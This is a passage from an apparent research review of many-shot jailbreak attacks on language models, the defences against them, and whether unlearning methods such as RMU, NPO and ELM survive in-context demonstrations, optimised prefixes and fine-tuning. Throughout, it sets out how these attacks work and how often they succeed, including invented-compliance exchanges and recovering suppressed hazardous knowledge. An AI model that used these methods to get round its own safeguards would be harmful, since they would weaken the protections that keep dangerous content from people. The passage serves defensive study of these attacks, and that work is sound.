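Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the difference to the made-up labels in their training data. They report that without these labels, the fine-tuned model did not generalise beyond its training set. The labels can't be the whole explanation, because Anil and colleagues also trained on harmful demonstrations followed by good answers, and their slope stayed steep even on tests like the training examples.

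The length of the training prompts is a more promising explanation for the difference between the two results. Anil and colleagues trained on 1 to 10 demonstrations and tested on up to 30, so most of their test prompts were longer than any in training. Ackerman and Panickssery never tested a prompt longer than the longest in training, so their model may have learned to resist attacks only at familiar lengths, without losing its general tendency to follow them. But if length explained the whole difference, the curve in the study by Anil and colleagues should have been flat up to ten demonstrations and then fallen. They instead describe a single slope that training left largely unchanged.

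The amount of training doesn't explain the difference, because the study that trained on less data did better. It used 4,000 examples of no more than 8,192 tokens each, or at most 33 million tokens, while the earlier study used up to a billion. The choice of model might explain it. Llama 3.1 8B is a small model, and in the Claude 2.0 family larger models learned faster from demonstrations on many tasks, so there may have been less in-context learning to suppress. The two studies also fitted different curves. A straight line can't distinguish a smaller exponent from a higher floor, because either would flatten the slope. The distinction hardly matters to a developer, since Anil and colleagues count both as real solutions.

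The studies' findings on role markers mostly agree, although they too seem to conflict at first. Anil and colleagues tested insults and found that changing the markers did not change the slope. Ackerman and Panickssery found that made-up labels flattened the untrained model's slope on all three sets of harmful requests but not on insults, where it went from −0.057 to −0.062.

Researchers could settle the rest by training four copies of one model, two on at most 10 demonstrations and two on up to 65. They would use made-up labels for one copy in each pair, then test all four with several hundred demonstrations.

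### How much the projection to 256 demonstrations can bear

To arrive at their projection, Ackerman and Panickssery first judged, from results in other conditions, that failures on the first set of harmful requests begin when the NLL reaches about 1.0. The trained model's line starts at 1.25 and appears to fall by 0.029 with each doubling of the demonstrations, so

$$1.25 - 0.029\,\log_2 n = 1.0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \log_2 n \approx 8.6,\quad n \approx 390$$

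which they give roughly as $2^8$. Small changes in the inputs move the answer a long way. The confidence interval for the slope runs from −0.034 to −0.023, and its two ends give about 160 and 1,900 demonstrations. Moving the threshold from 1.0 to 1.05 or 0.95 gives about 120 or 1,300.

The threshold itself is doubtful, because no single NLL value separates safe from unsafe behavior in these results. On the same scale, the untrained model had an NLL of about 0.96 with four demonstrations and real markers, and roughly 5% of its replies were inappropriate. With 48 demonstrations and made-up labels, its NLL was lower, about 0.86, but only 1% of its replies were inappropriate. The projection therefore supports little more than a rough estimate of hundreds, or perhaps a couple of thousand.

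On the other sets, the fitted lines imply that the model would never fail, but that prediction is no better supported beyond 48 demonstrations. Ackerman and Panickssery acknowledge that the slope might turn downwards in longer prompts. They reply that Anil and colleagues saw no such turn in larger models given hundreds of demonstrations, but those models had not had this training.

The model's context window may not protect it either. Ackerman and Panickssery put the window at 8,192 tokens, but Chen and colleagues attacked this model with 256 demonstrations, and Kim and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 models on prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. The longer test is therefore feasible.

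### Which examples the model should learn from

Suppose a customer pastes three old bills into the billing model, each with an explanation she found clear, and asks it to explain a fourth in the same style. The model should learn from her examples but not from fifty poems, even though both would be demonstrations in the context window.

In Ackerman and Panickssery's data, the model couldn't use role alone to distinguish attacks from harmless puzzles, because half of the attacks, like the puzzles, were inside a user's message. It had to use content, and insults and harmful answers are fairly easy to recognise. A poem is not objectionable in itself, so to disregard it, the billing model must be good at recognising what is off-topic. In earlier experiments, topic-limited models often got this wrong even without an attack.

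Fine-tuning can also damage in-context learning as a whole. Lee, Sohn and Lee (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning*, analyse how this happens in a model simple enough to solve exactly. It has one layer of linear attention, a version of attention without the usual step that turns scores into proportions. Each task is to predict a number $y$ from a list of $d$ numbers $x$ by the rule

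$$y = \theta^{\top}x + \text{noise}$$

The vector $\theta$ defines the task. Pretraining teaches the model to work out $\theta$ from examples in the prompt, and fine-tuning then teaches it one task, $\theta_0$, using prompts that contain no examples.

The layer's weights are a query-key matrix, which determines how the model compares the current input with the examples, and a value matrix, which determines what information it takes from them. The table shows the error after subtracting the unavoidable noise. A model that always answers zero would have an error of 1 on $\theta_0$. The last two columns assume unlimited examples. The opposite task is $-\theta_0$.

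| Training | Trained task, no examples | Trained task, with examples | Opposite task, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Fine-tuning the value matrix only | $2/(d+4)$ | $1/(d+4)^2$ | $1/(d+4)^2$ |
| Value matrix only, with examples in some training prompts | $2/(d+4)$ | 0 | $4/(d+4)^2$ |

With $d = 5$, the fractions in the third row are about 0.22 and 0.01, and the last fraction in the fourth row is about 0.05.

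A model with all its weights fine-tuned answers perfectly without examples, but its answers become useless when the prompt includes them, even on the task it has just learned. The optimal solution stores $\theta_0$ in the value matrix and erases the part of the query-key matrix that compares inputs, since a prompt without examples has nothing to compare. When examples appear, the model averages over all the inputs in the prompt, and that average tends to zero. Freezing the query-key matrix prevents this but slightly reduces accuracy.

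A billing model in the second row's condition would, in a sense, be safe from the fifty poems, but it couldn't help the customer with three bills. Training only the value matrix would keep the ability she needs, but presumably also the ability the poems rely on. This is an inference, because the analysis includes nothing resembling a refusal or a harmful demonstration.

The fourth row is relevant to Ackerman and Panickssery's number puzzles. Including examples of the trained task in the training prompts makes the model better at learning that task from examples but worse at learning other tasks, and the decline is greater for less similar tasks. If real models behave the same way, legitimate demonstrations in a safety training set mainly protect the model's ability to learn the same kinds of task in context.

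Lee and colleagues saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned Qwen2.5 3B Instruct on humanities questions from MMLU. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the model's accuracy on prompts without examples but lowered it on prompts with seven. Training only the value matrix avoided this drop. Adding examples during training improved results on the humanities further but reduced accuracy with examples on science and mathematics.

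Other trained defences have had more familiar drawbacks. Chen and colleagues compared two, MTSA and MUSE, which fine-tune a model to withstand attacks spread over several turns. MUSE cut the success rate of many-shot attacks on Llama 3.1 8B from 63.5% to 25.0%, but it also raised the refusal rate for harmless requests that look dangerous from 9% to 28%. MTSA was slightly less effective against the attacks, and both methods lowered the model's general test scores.

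### One refusal at the end of the prompt

Chen and colleagues' own defence, SafeEnd, does not change the model's weights. After the user's request, it adds a single exchange in which someone asks for help with wrongdoing and the assistant refuses. This exchange is the same for every user and every model.

| Model | Many-shot success, no defence | With SafeEnd |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.5% | 4.2% |
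| Qwen2.5 7B | 39.5% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% | 4.2% |

These figures are for HarmBench requests, and a second benchmark gave similar results. Chen and colleagues present them as results for 32 demonstrations, but in their test of longer prompts, Qwen's undefended rate was 22.0% at 32 demonstrations and 39.5% at 256. The undefended column therefore probably mixes prompts of different lengths, so the size of the improvement at any one length is uncertain. The defended rates are more certain, because for the two open-weight models they stayed at or below about 4% from 32 to 256 demonstrations.

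The position of the exchange in the prompt made a large difference. On Llama, the success rate was 58.0% when the exchange came at the start, 42.5% when the same exchange came in the middle and 4.2% when it came at the end. This largely explains why the twenty refusals that Anil and colleagues put before the user's text had so little effect.

Results on ordinary tasks suggest that ending a prompt with a refusal of some other request does not keep harmful answers rare merely by confusing the model. Llama's score on school mathematics fell only from 78.1% to 77.8%, and its refusals of harmless requests on two benchmarks rose by less than half a percentage point. Qwen's refusals doubled on one of these benchmarks, but only from 1.6% to 3.2%.

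The tests did not include attackers who knew about the added exchange and adapted to it, and one automated classifier did the main grading. The fixed refusal concerns wrongdoing, so it might have no effect against fifty poems. The billing company would have to write its own exchange, in which the model politely refuses an off-topic request, and check that the model would still explain customers' bills.

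### Examples next to a defensive system prompt

Many developers put a safety instruction in the system prompt, and some add examples of good behaviour. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, tested whether the two work well together. One of their system prompts describes the model as a safe and harmless assistant, and the other describes its task as giving safe responses. They extended each prompt with either three ordinary questions and answers or three refusals of harmful requests. They then applied six known jailbreaks, mostly role-play and manipulative instructions, to 520 harmful requests. None of the six was a many-shot attack.

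The table gives the share of safe responses for each combination, as judged by another language model.

| Model | Role prompt alone | Ordinary examples added | Refusals added | Task prompt alone | Ordinary examples added | Refusals added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu 7B | 94.9% | 99.2% | 98.8% | 96.0% | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 98.8% | 99.8% | 96.9% | 93.1% | 97.8% | 82.4% |
| Llama 2 7B | 95.5% | 95.1% | 97.7% | 92.7% | 83.0% | 92.8% |
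| Qwen 7B | 94.6% | 95.2% | 99.1% | 96.5% | 75.3% | 82.9% |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning | 90.8% | 85.8% | 77.6% | 77.4% | 72.5% | 61.5% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that examples strengthen role prompts by an average of about 2 points and weaken task prompts by 6.6 to 8.7 points. The claim about task prompts is better supported. The averages for role prompts leave out the reasoning model, while those for task prompts include it. Over all five models, role prompts gained 0.1 points from ordinary examples and lost 0.9 from refusals. Averaged across all four of the study's benchmarks, the effect on role prompts was also slightly negative.

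The paper attributes the damage to task prompts to dilution, meaning that the instruction gets less attention as the examples add more text. If so, the refusals, which it describes as the longer examples, should do more harm. But for Llama 2 and Qwen 7B, the three ordinary questions did much more harm than the refusals.

Harmless demonstrations can make a model less safe. Adding three questions on topics such as the capital of France lowered Qwen 7B's rate of safe responses from 96.5% to 75.3%, and examples of refusing made the reasoning model less likely to refuse. A company that adds demonstrations to its system prompt for another purpose, such as setting the format of replies, should repeat its safety tests afterwards.

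### Guards outside the weights

SafeEnd, defensive system prompts, bans on invented assistant turns, and the stripping of role markers are all part of the service around the model.

Stripping markers was surprisingly effective on the untrained Llama model. When Ackerman and Panickssery replaced the real labels with made-up ones, 99% to 100% of the model's replies to harmful requests were appropriate, even after the longest attacks. The method was much less effective against insults, where 27% to 46% of replies were appropriate, depending on the judge. The researchers suspect that such a small model has trouble recognising a conversation under unfamiliar labels. If so, the method would be less effective on better models. On Claude 2.0, changing the markers had, if anything, helped the attacker.

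Classifiers can screen the prompt, the reply or both. Chen and colleagues tried a prompt filter that rejects text to which a language model assigns low probability. It lowered the success rate on Llama only from 63.5% to 56.5%, as expected when the demonstrations are fluent prose. A filter could instead detect long runs of questions and answers, but it could also flag honest users who paste in transcripts. A classifier that receives only the reply avoids this problem, because the number of demonstrations in the prompt can't influence it. For the billing company, a small model that checks whether each reply concerns a bill might be the simplest protection available.

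Anthropic also relies on such layers, as it said in the Claude Opus 4 system card and again when it introduced Fable 5.2. The 25% success rate for many-shot attacks in that card therefore measures the model alone, and the share of harmful answers that would have reached a customer may have been lower.

Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can drop any or all of these guards, but resistance trained into the weights comes with the download. That is partly why Ackerman and Panickssery recommend their method for open models. Such training would restrain people who can only write prompts, such as the customers of a small firm that hosts the model without any filters, but someone who downloaded the model could fine-tune the resistance away.

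## Demonstrations given to unlearned models

Refusal training, access locks and resistance training leave the restricted ability in the model and are meant to control when it appears. Unlearning is meant to remove the ability, so that demonstrations can't bring it out. If a model has really lost its knowledge of dangerous viruses, it may learn from a prompt full of solved virus questions how to lay out an answer, but not which answer to a new question is right.

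Researchers have given demonstrations to models trained with at least nine unlearning methods, and their results conflict. Many of the models did not recover. But a model can get a question wrong because it lacks the fact or because damage from the training has left it unable to answer questions of that kind, and its accuracy may be the same in both cases.

### How RMU, NPO and ELM work

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) scrambles the model's processing of restricted text. At one chosen layer, training pulls the activations $h(x_f)$ for restricted text $x_f$ towards a fixed random vector $u$, scaled by $c$. It also keeps the activations for permitted text $x_r$ close to their original values $h_0(x_r)$:

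$$L = \lVert h(x_f) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha\,\lVert h(x_r) - h_0(x_r) \rVert^2$$

The later layers then get much the same meaningless signal from every restricted passage. Circuit breaking is similar, but it turns activations away from their original direction instead of towards a random one.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) adapts DPO by keeping only the rejected answer from each pair. A cruder method would push the probability of restricted answers down without limit, which soon reduces a model to gibberish. NPO slows down as it succeeds. Let $r$ be the model's current probability for a restricted answer divided by its original probability. The answer's pull on the weights is then proportional to

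$$\frac{2r^{\beta}}{1+r^{\beta}}$$

This starts at 1 and shrinks towards 0 as the answer becomes unlikely. The constant $\beta$ sets how quickly that happens.

Erasure of language memory (ELM) finds the words that mark expertise in the restricted subject by comparing the model's next-word probabilities after two prefixes, one that suggests an expert and one that suggests a novice. It then trains the model to match its own predictions, adjusted to make those words less likely.

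### Solved questions in the prompt

In *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2027) added harder tests to the WMDP benchmark under the name WMDP++. They applied five unlearning methods (RMU, NPO, ELM, SimNPO and OrthoGrad) to two small open-weight models, Llama 3 8B and Zephyr 7B. SimNPO drops NPO's comparison with the original model, and OrthoGrad removes the part of each update that conflicts with a sample of permitted text.

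The demonstrations came from three sources: WMDP's restricted biology questions, safe questions on neighbouring topics that GPT-5.2 wrote for the study, and school and college biology questions from MMLU. The researchers scored each model on which of the four answer letters it gave the highest probability, so a model could not lose marks by failing to answer. The table gives accuracy on the restricted biology questions.

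| Model | No demonstrations | Restricted questions as demonstrations | Safe neighbouring questions | School and college questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 69.1% | 70.9% | 70.2% | 67.6% |
| Llama, RMU | 25.0% | 24.7% | 24.7% | 24.7% |
| Llama, ELM | 33.2% | 29.6% | 34.3% | 39.1% |
| Llama, NPO | 29.5% | 24.7% | 25.7% | 26.5% |
| Llama, SimNPO | 26.1% | 24.7% | 24.7% | 24.7% |
| Llama, OrthoGrad | 27.4% | 24.7% | 24.7% | 24.8% |
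| Zephyr, original | 65.9% | 65.0% | 64.2% | 63.6% |
| Zephyr, RMU | 31.7% | 24.9% | 24.4% | 28.6% |
| Zephyr, ELM | 26.6% | 39.7% | 47.1% | 55.8% |
| Zephyr, NPO | 25.3% | 24.7% | 24.7% | 24.7% |
| Zephyr, SimNPO | 45.6% | 26.6% | 26.8% | 26.7% |
| Zephyr, OrthoGrad | 30.7% | 26.6% | 26.6% | 28.8% |

Only the ELM models gained from demonstrations. Zephyr's accuracy rose from 26.6% to 55.8%, recovering about three-quarters of what it had lost, even though the demonstrations were ordinary exam questions with nothing restricted in them. ELM's score generally rose with the number of demonstrations but dipped slightly at the highest numbers. The other methods' scores stayed flat however many demonstrations were given.

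Of ELM's three results, correct answers to restricted questions helped least. If the model treats demonstrations as evidence about the task, they should have helped most, because they are the best evidence that the prompt calls for such answers. One explanation is that restricted material in the demonstrations itself triggers the suppression that ELM trained in, while harmless material before the question makes the prompt less like the text on which the suppression works.

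*Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (Jang, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence for this. When the researchers put a passage of unrelated text in another language before each question, the accuracy of Zephyr with ELM rose from about 30% to 57.3%. Although the passage demonstrated nothing, it worked as well as the exam questions did for Diamant and colleagues. It also raised the scores of ELM versions of Mistral and Llama 3 to between 47% and 59%, but had no comparable effect on any other method. When Jang and colleagues instead gave the ELM model five solved questions from the restricted benchmark, they saw no useful recovery. That fits the order in the table, although Diamant and colleagues got a moderate gain from the same kind of example.

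### Resistance or breakdown

Nine of the ten unlearned models stayed below 40% whatever demonstrations they got, but Diamant and colleagues ran a control that casts doubt on whether most of them are robust. They gave the models safe biology questions, with and without other safe questions as demonstrations. The last column of the next table gives the models' accuracy on restricted questions after an optimised prompt.

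| Model | Safe questions, no demonstrations | Safe questions, safe demonstrations | Restricted questions, optimised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, RMU | 26% | 25% | 28.1% |
| Llama, ELM | 48% | 46% | 49.1% |
| Llama, NPO | 36% | 25% | 54.2% |
| Llama, SimNPO | 29% | 25% | 60.1% |
| Llama, OrthoGrad | 38% | 25% | 62.5% |
| Zephyr, RMU | 47% | 25% | 36.4% |
| Zephyr, ELM | 28% | 93% | 49.3% |
| Zephyr, NPO | 26% | 25% | 51.7% |
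| Zephyr, SimNPO | 67% | 25% | 41.4% |
| Zephyr, OrthoGrad | 36% | 25% | 47.4% |

The original models got 98% to 100% of the safe questions right. The unlearned models did far worse even without demonstrations, so unlearning had damaged much of their knowledge of harmless biology. With demonstrations, all eight models that had not been through ELM scored exactly 25%.

Zephyr with SimNPO is the clearest case. Without demonstrations, it answered 67% of the safe questions and 45.6% of the restricted ones correctly, so it still had much of the knowledge. Adding a few solved questions as demonstrations lowered both scores to about chance. Demonstrations don't change weights, so they must have stopped the model from using that knowledge rather than erased it.

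Of the thirty scores that unlearned models received on restricted questions after seeing demonstrations, twelve are either 24.67% or 24.74%. Different methods applied to different models would be unlikely to produce the same score if the models were working through the questions. More likely, these models picked the same letter nearly every time, and that letter is correct for just under a quarter of the questions. Diamant and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, but counting the letters each model chose would confirm or refute it.

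The control has some weaknesses. It has only 100 biology questions, which other language models checked because the researchers had a human expert only for the cybersecurity set. The original models' near-perfect scores also show that the questions are much easier than the restricted ones. But this makes the collapse more striking, since a loss of specialist knowledge would not explain it.

The optimised prompts give a second reason to doubt that the knowledge had gone. For each unlearned model, a search program built a prefix that made the model's internal activations resemble those of the original. The same prefix preceded every question, so it could not contain the answers. The score of Llama unlearned with OrthoGrad rose to 62.5%, against 69.1% for the original, although demonstrations had left it at chance. The attack needs the weights of both models, and anyone who has the original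 has no reason to unlock the unlearned copy. But the attack shows that most of these methods left much of the knowledge in place, and that demonstrations were the wrong way to reach it.

Diamant and colleagues also tried an attack in which the prompt contains invented exchanges where the assistant agrees to comply with anything. It failed on every Llama model. Such exchanges signal that the model should stop refusing, but an unlearned model isn't refusing.

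RMU held up best, with only 28.1% and 36.4% after the optimised prompts. Jang and colleagues also trained probes to read the correct answer from Zephyr's activations after RMU, and found nothing meaningful. But when Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, fine-tuned the same RMU version of Zephyr on ordinary web text for 1,000 steps, its accuracy on the restricted biology questions returned to 65.7%, against 66.3% before unlearning. RMU therefore seems to protect this model against people who can only write prompts, but the knowledge remains in the weights, where anyone who can train the model can recover it.

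### More answers or better answers

Some early reports of recovery through demonstrations were based on tests of models that had stopped answering. Doshi and Stickland tested RMU and LLMU, a method that makes a model less likely to produce restricted text, and counted a question as wrong if the model gave no valid answer. Several of their models scored well below the 25% expected from guessing. They then put five solved questions on an unrelated subject, such as law or chemistry, before each biology question.

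The results list the model's accuracy over all questions and its accuracy over those it answered. Dividing the first by the second gives the share of questions it answered. After LLMU training to forget biology in general, Llama 3 8B answered only about 20% of the questions and got 57% of those right. With five chemistry questions in the prompt, it answered about 62% and got 64% of those right, close to the original model's 70%. The demonstrations mainly made the model answer more often, and its accuracy on the questions it answered shows that it had kept much of its knowledge of biology.

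The RMU version of Llama behaved differently on WMDP's biology questions. Showing it five mathematics questions first raised the share it answered from about 36% to 70%, but 30% of its answers were correct both before and after. Its overall score doubled because it answered more questions, with no sign that it knew more. Diamant and colleagues avoided this confusion by always taking the most likely letter as the model's answer, which partly explains why they saw so little recovery.

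Doshi and Stickland report that scores rose more than tenfold, but the increases came from translating the questions, not from demonstrations, and the starting scores were only 1% and 3%. The paper also lists only the most successful of many prompts for each model, which makes the typical effect look larger than it was.

An older test, described in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (Lynch, Guo and colleagues, 2024), used background text instead of solved questions. It examined a Llama 2 model that its developers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books by replacing the books' special terms with generic ones. GPT-4 rated how much the model's writing revealed about the books, and this "familiarity" score was 77% lower than the original model's. Adding either the opening lines of the first book or a general summary of the series to the prompt raised the score. Lynch and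 colleagues tried to keep the answers out of the summaries, but the summaries name the main characters and places, so the model may have copied some of what it appeared to remember.

The unlearned model's results on trivia questions, obtained without any such text, are more telling. It did about as well as the original, and slightly better when it had to write short answers. The training had taught it to avoid certain names in its prose, and the familiarity score measured only this avoidance.

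### RepSelect and the effect of light unlearning

In WMDP++, NPO looked resistant to demonstrations. *RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026), which mainly introduces a new method, found nearly the opposite.

Sondej and colleagues argue that unlearning fails because it changes the wrong parts of the model. For each weight matrix they examined, they found the directions along which the activations for restricted text vary most. In a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the top 50 of these directions also accounted for 36% of the variation on harmless biology text. These directions correspond to very common words and broad terms such as "virus". Damaging them hurts the model generally, and further training on the subject quickly repairs them. In the part of the weights the researchers analysed, the unlearning method RepSelect put only about 6% of its change into those 50 directions, compared with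 33% to 41% for other unlearning methods and 34% for an attacker's fine-tuning.

RepSelect first trains a temporary add-on that brings the restricted behaviour out, so that there is something to remove. It then works out the weight change that would make the restricted text less likely, and finds that change's 512 strongest directions $v_i$, with strengths $\lambda_i$. Before applying the change, it shrinks the part of each activation $a$ that lies along them:

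$$a' = a - \sum_{i=1}^{512}\left(1 - \frac{\lambda_{\min}}{\lambda_i}\right)\langle a, v_i\rangle\, v_i$$

The method shrinks a direction fifty times as strong as the weakest of the 512 to a fiftieth of its size and leaves the weakest unchanged. It treats the output side of each matrix the same way. The remaining change falls mostly on weaker directions, which respond to narrow details of the restricted material.

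To compare methods fairly, Sondej and colleagues stopped training once the model's predictions on Wikipedia text had moved a small, fixed distance (a KL divergence of 0.01) from the original model's. They then gave the models five or ten solved questions from the restricted subject. The table shows Llama 3.1 8B's biology scores. UNDIAL trains a model on an adjusted copy of its own predictions, and GradDiff raises the error on restricted text while keeping it low on permitted text.

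| Method | No demonstrations | Five | Ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.495 | 0.517 | 0.549 |
| NPO | 0.139 | 0.511 | 0.544 |
| UNDIAL | 0.132 | 0.510 | 0.539 |
| GradDiff | 0.320 | 0.394 | 0.415 |
| RMU | 0.205 | 0.294 | 0.318 |
| SimNPO | 0.084 | 0.148 | 0.157 |
| RepSelect | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

The first column shows that NPO did lower the score even under so strict a limit, from 0.495 to 0.139. Five demonstrations brought it back to within 0.006 of the original model's score, so they recovered knowledge that training had hidden.

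In a separate experiment, the researchers tuned the same methods to withstand fine-tuning rather than demonstrations. On the measure used there, NPO scored 0.136 before any attack and the original model scored 0.160, so NPO had removed very little in that case.

The studies differed in how hard they trained their models, which probably explains most of the disagreement with WMDP++. Diamant and colleagues looked for settings that most reduced accuracy on restricted questions with little loss of general ability, but NPO still caused a considerable loss. Llama's accuracy fell from 60% to 49% on MMLU, and from 75% to 54% on MMLU's school and college biology questions. A model this damaged seems unable to use demonstrations at all. NPO left the model largely intact under the limit that Sondej and colleagues set, so it could still respond to examples.

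Arora and colleagues saw a similar change in small transformers, where light fine-tuning mainly lowered the model's prior for a task and heavy fine-tuning damaged its knowledge of the task. The two unlearning studies also used different versions of Llama and different scores, so a direct test of the explanation wouldQ train one model with one method at several strengths and use the same demonstrations each time.

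RepSelect's score of 0.001 is impressive but a little suspicious. Sondej and colleagues describe it in one place as accuracy and in another as the average probability of each token in the correct answer. If it is accuracy over four options, a model without the knowledge would score about 0.25 by guessing. If it is a probability per token, a fluent model without the knowledge would still assign a fair probability to the common words in the answer. Under either definition, 0.001 is lower than a model without the knowledge would score, so the training has apparently pushed the correct answers down instead of just deleting the knowledge.

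General damage is not the cause, since RepSelect kept the models within one or two points of their original MMLU scores, but damage confined to biology could be. Testing the models with safe biology questions after safe demonstrations, the method Diamant and colleagues used, would settle whether it is.

The study also tested removing a tendency to give harmful answers to questions about animals, rather than removing knowledge. RMU lowered the average probability of such answers in Llama from 0.156 to 0.004, but five demonstrations raised it to 0.178, close to the original model's 0.200 under the same prompt. The same five-shot test had recovered much less of the biology knowledge that RMU had suppressed. If the billing company used RMU to remove its model's habit of writing verse, the fifty poems might well bring it back. With five demonstrations, the probability of harmful answers stayed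 at 0.013 for RepSelect and at 0.031 or less for GradDiff and SimNPO. RMU also resisted the demonstrations on Qwen3.5 9B.

### Reintroducing knowledge through the prompt

All of these tests look for knowledge that may still be in the weights. Shumailov and colleagues, whose tiger example shows how a user can supply an erased concept, go further and argue that even complete removal would not be enough. Their argument, which concerns dangerous or forbidden content and not privacy, has four premises:

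1. Simpler facts, which they call axioms, are enough to define the restricted concept, which they call a theorem.
2. Permitted tasks need the same simpler facts, so the developer has to leave them in the model.
3. The model can pick up a new concept from a description in its prompt and reason with it.
4. The user can write that description.

Let $M$ be the original model, $\hat{M}$ the unlearned one and $\hat{X}$ the restricted questions. The conclusion is that, for some prompt,

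$$\hat{M}(\text{prompt} + \hat{X}) \approx M(\hat{X})$$

As Shumailov and colleagues point out, this applies even to a model that never saw the data, so better unlearning can't answer it.

The claim that simpler facts define the restricted concept is plausible for a tiger but much less so for arbitrary details. Nobody can derive the text of a sonnet or the result of an unpublished experiment from general knowledge, so a user would have to include all of it in the prompt. The claim about permitted tasks is hard to dispute in biology or chemistry, where harmless and dangerous work rely on mostly the same basic knowledge. A user must already know enough to write the description, and the people a developer most wants to stop may know too little.

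The remaining question is whether the model can learn from the prompt, which has to be measured. Models that never saw the restricted data can, as O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did when they used the passages they were given, but unlearned models often can't.

Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need to filter prompts and replies, though they expect filters to have limits because the harm in a request can depend on its context. They also consider explicitly teaching a model that some knowledge is off limits. The developer would then have to foresee every harmful use, and an attacker could learn from a refusal which idea was worth pursuing. The developer would also be relying on refusal training again, with the weaknesses that long runs of demonstrations exposed.

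In *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models*, Song, Guo and Lin (2026) made Mistral 7B forget parts of Python so that it could play a beginner whom human students teach. The heaviest unlearning reduced its accuracy from about 85% to below 50%. A second model then coached it by explaining its mistakes over several rounds. It did better afterward, though not as well as before unlearning. This improvement does not necessarily mean that conversation restored the lost knowledge.

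After each unsuccessful round, the researchers fine-tuned the beginner on the dialogue and the coach's feedback before it tried the question again, so the recovery cannot be attributed to the conversation alone. They did not test a model that only read the explanations. The study therefore supports earlier findings that retraining partly restores unlearned knowledge, but it does not show whether the same dialogue in a prompt would have had any effect.

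### Models that can't use what the prompt contains

*Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (Peng, Afshar and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether unlearned models can use removed information when the prompt supplies it. It used TOFU, a benchmark of invented authors whose biographies models learn through fine-tuning. The models then unlearned 5% of these biographies. The researchers asked about the forgotten authors both with no help and with the correct answer written in the prompt, where the model only had to read and repeat it.

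All six unlearning methods tested made Gemma 2B worse at using restricted information supplied in the prompt, by between 15.5% and 100%. On Qwen3 8B, five of the six caused losses of 13.4% to 100%, and UNDIAL did little damage. RMU was the worst of the methods examined most closely. Even with the correct answer in the prompt, the RMU models' answers scored 0.00 for Gemma and 0.05 for Qwen on a scale from 0 to 1, and the output was often a string of meaningless fragments. This is to be expected from RMU's design, because its training pushes activations for the restricted text towards a random vector without distinguishing text the model has memorized from text the user has just pasted.

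This looks like the same kind of damage as the fall to chance in WMDP++, although the two experiments used different material. It also shows that Shumailov and colleagues are only partly right to treat a model that never saw the data as the limit of what unlearning can achieve. Such a model is the limit for removing knowledge but not for preventing use, because a damaged model can fail at tasks that a model never trained on the data could do. For example, an RMU model may return nonsense when a user describes a tiger to it.

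Peng and colleagues regard the damage as a fault and add a term to the training objective to repair it. For each forgotten question $q$, they pair it with a context $c$ that contains the answer and penalise the distance between the unlearned model's predictions $p_w$ and the original's:

$$\lambda_c\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_w(\cdot \mid q, c)\,\big\Vert\,p_{\text{orig}}(\cdot \mid q, c)\big)$$

The model thus learns to use the fact when it appears in the prompt, but not to recall it unaided. With this term, RMU's score with the answer supplied rose to 0.99 on Gemma and 0.97 on Qwen, while its score without help stayed at 0.01 on both. General ability fell by two or three points. The term also repaired NPO but increased recall somewhat, raising its score without help on Gemma from 0.19 to 0.25.

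Peng and colleagues are concerned with benign but protected material. Suppose a patient has a hospital erase her records from its model, then later pastes in a letter from her doctor and asks what it means. The model should know nothing about her until she supplies the letter, and should then explain it correctly. For a developer who wants to keep a model from helping with a dangerous virus, the same behaviour is the problem that Shumailov and colleagues describe. Such a developer might prefer plain RMU and count the model's failure to read supplied text as an extra safeguard.

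It would be a crude one. The damage reaches harmless neighbouring subjects, as the safe biology questions show, so a medical student who included solved exam questions in a prompt would get worse answers as a result. It also gives users no explanation, whereas a refusal at least shows them that the model has declined.

The repair might also weaken a restriction in a way that Peng and colleagues did not measure. Their term teaches the model to behave like the original whenever the context contains the answer. The repaired models still did much better than the unrepaired ones when the context was noisy or contradictory. But Peng and colleagues did not test solved questions about other authors, which would resemble the original material without giving the answer. If the model responded to those as the original would, the repair would again let users recover the unlearned knowledge as well as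 supply it.

A developer could try to serve both aims by adding the term for private records and leaving it out for pathogens, since the developer picks all the examples that the term uses. Whether one model can treat the two differently is unknown, because each of these experiments involved unlearning only one kind of material.

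## Demonstrations given to models never trained on the restricted material

When an unlearned model answers a restricted question correctly after a few demonstrations, it may be using knowledge that its developer failed to remove. If the developer instead filtered the material out of the training data, the weights should not contain that knowledge. The model could still answer correctly by finding the answer in the prompt, working it out from other things it learned, or guessing from the wording of the options. The filter may also have missed some of the material.

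Models never trained on the restricted material offer the clearest test of whether demonstrations can create an ability the model lacks. Researchers have built few of them, mostly small ones, because changing the data means repeating all of pretraining, which is expensive.

### Filtering out one branch of biology

O'Brien and colleagues wanted a model that knew ordinary biology but not the specialised material behind WMDP's biology questions. They had another language model list key terms from 24,453 documents on that material, then searched the training data for those terms. Documents with fewer than two of the terms stayed in without further checks. Most documents fell into this group, which reduced the computation needed for filtering.

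The strict filter discarded every document that this search flagged. A looser filter, used only in a short final phase of training on more instructive and specialised text, ran a small classifier on the flagged documents and kept those that looked like general biology. In that phase, the looser filter removed 5.0% of the documents and the strict filter removed 9.4%. Running the classifier took less than 1% as much computation as training.

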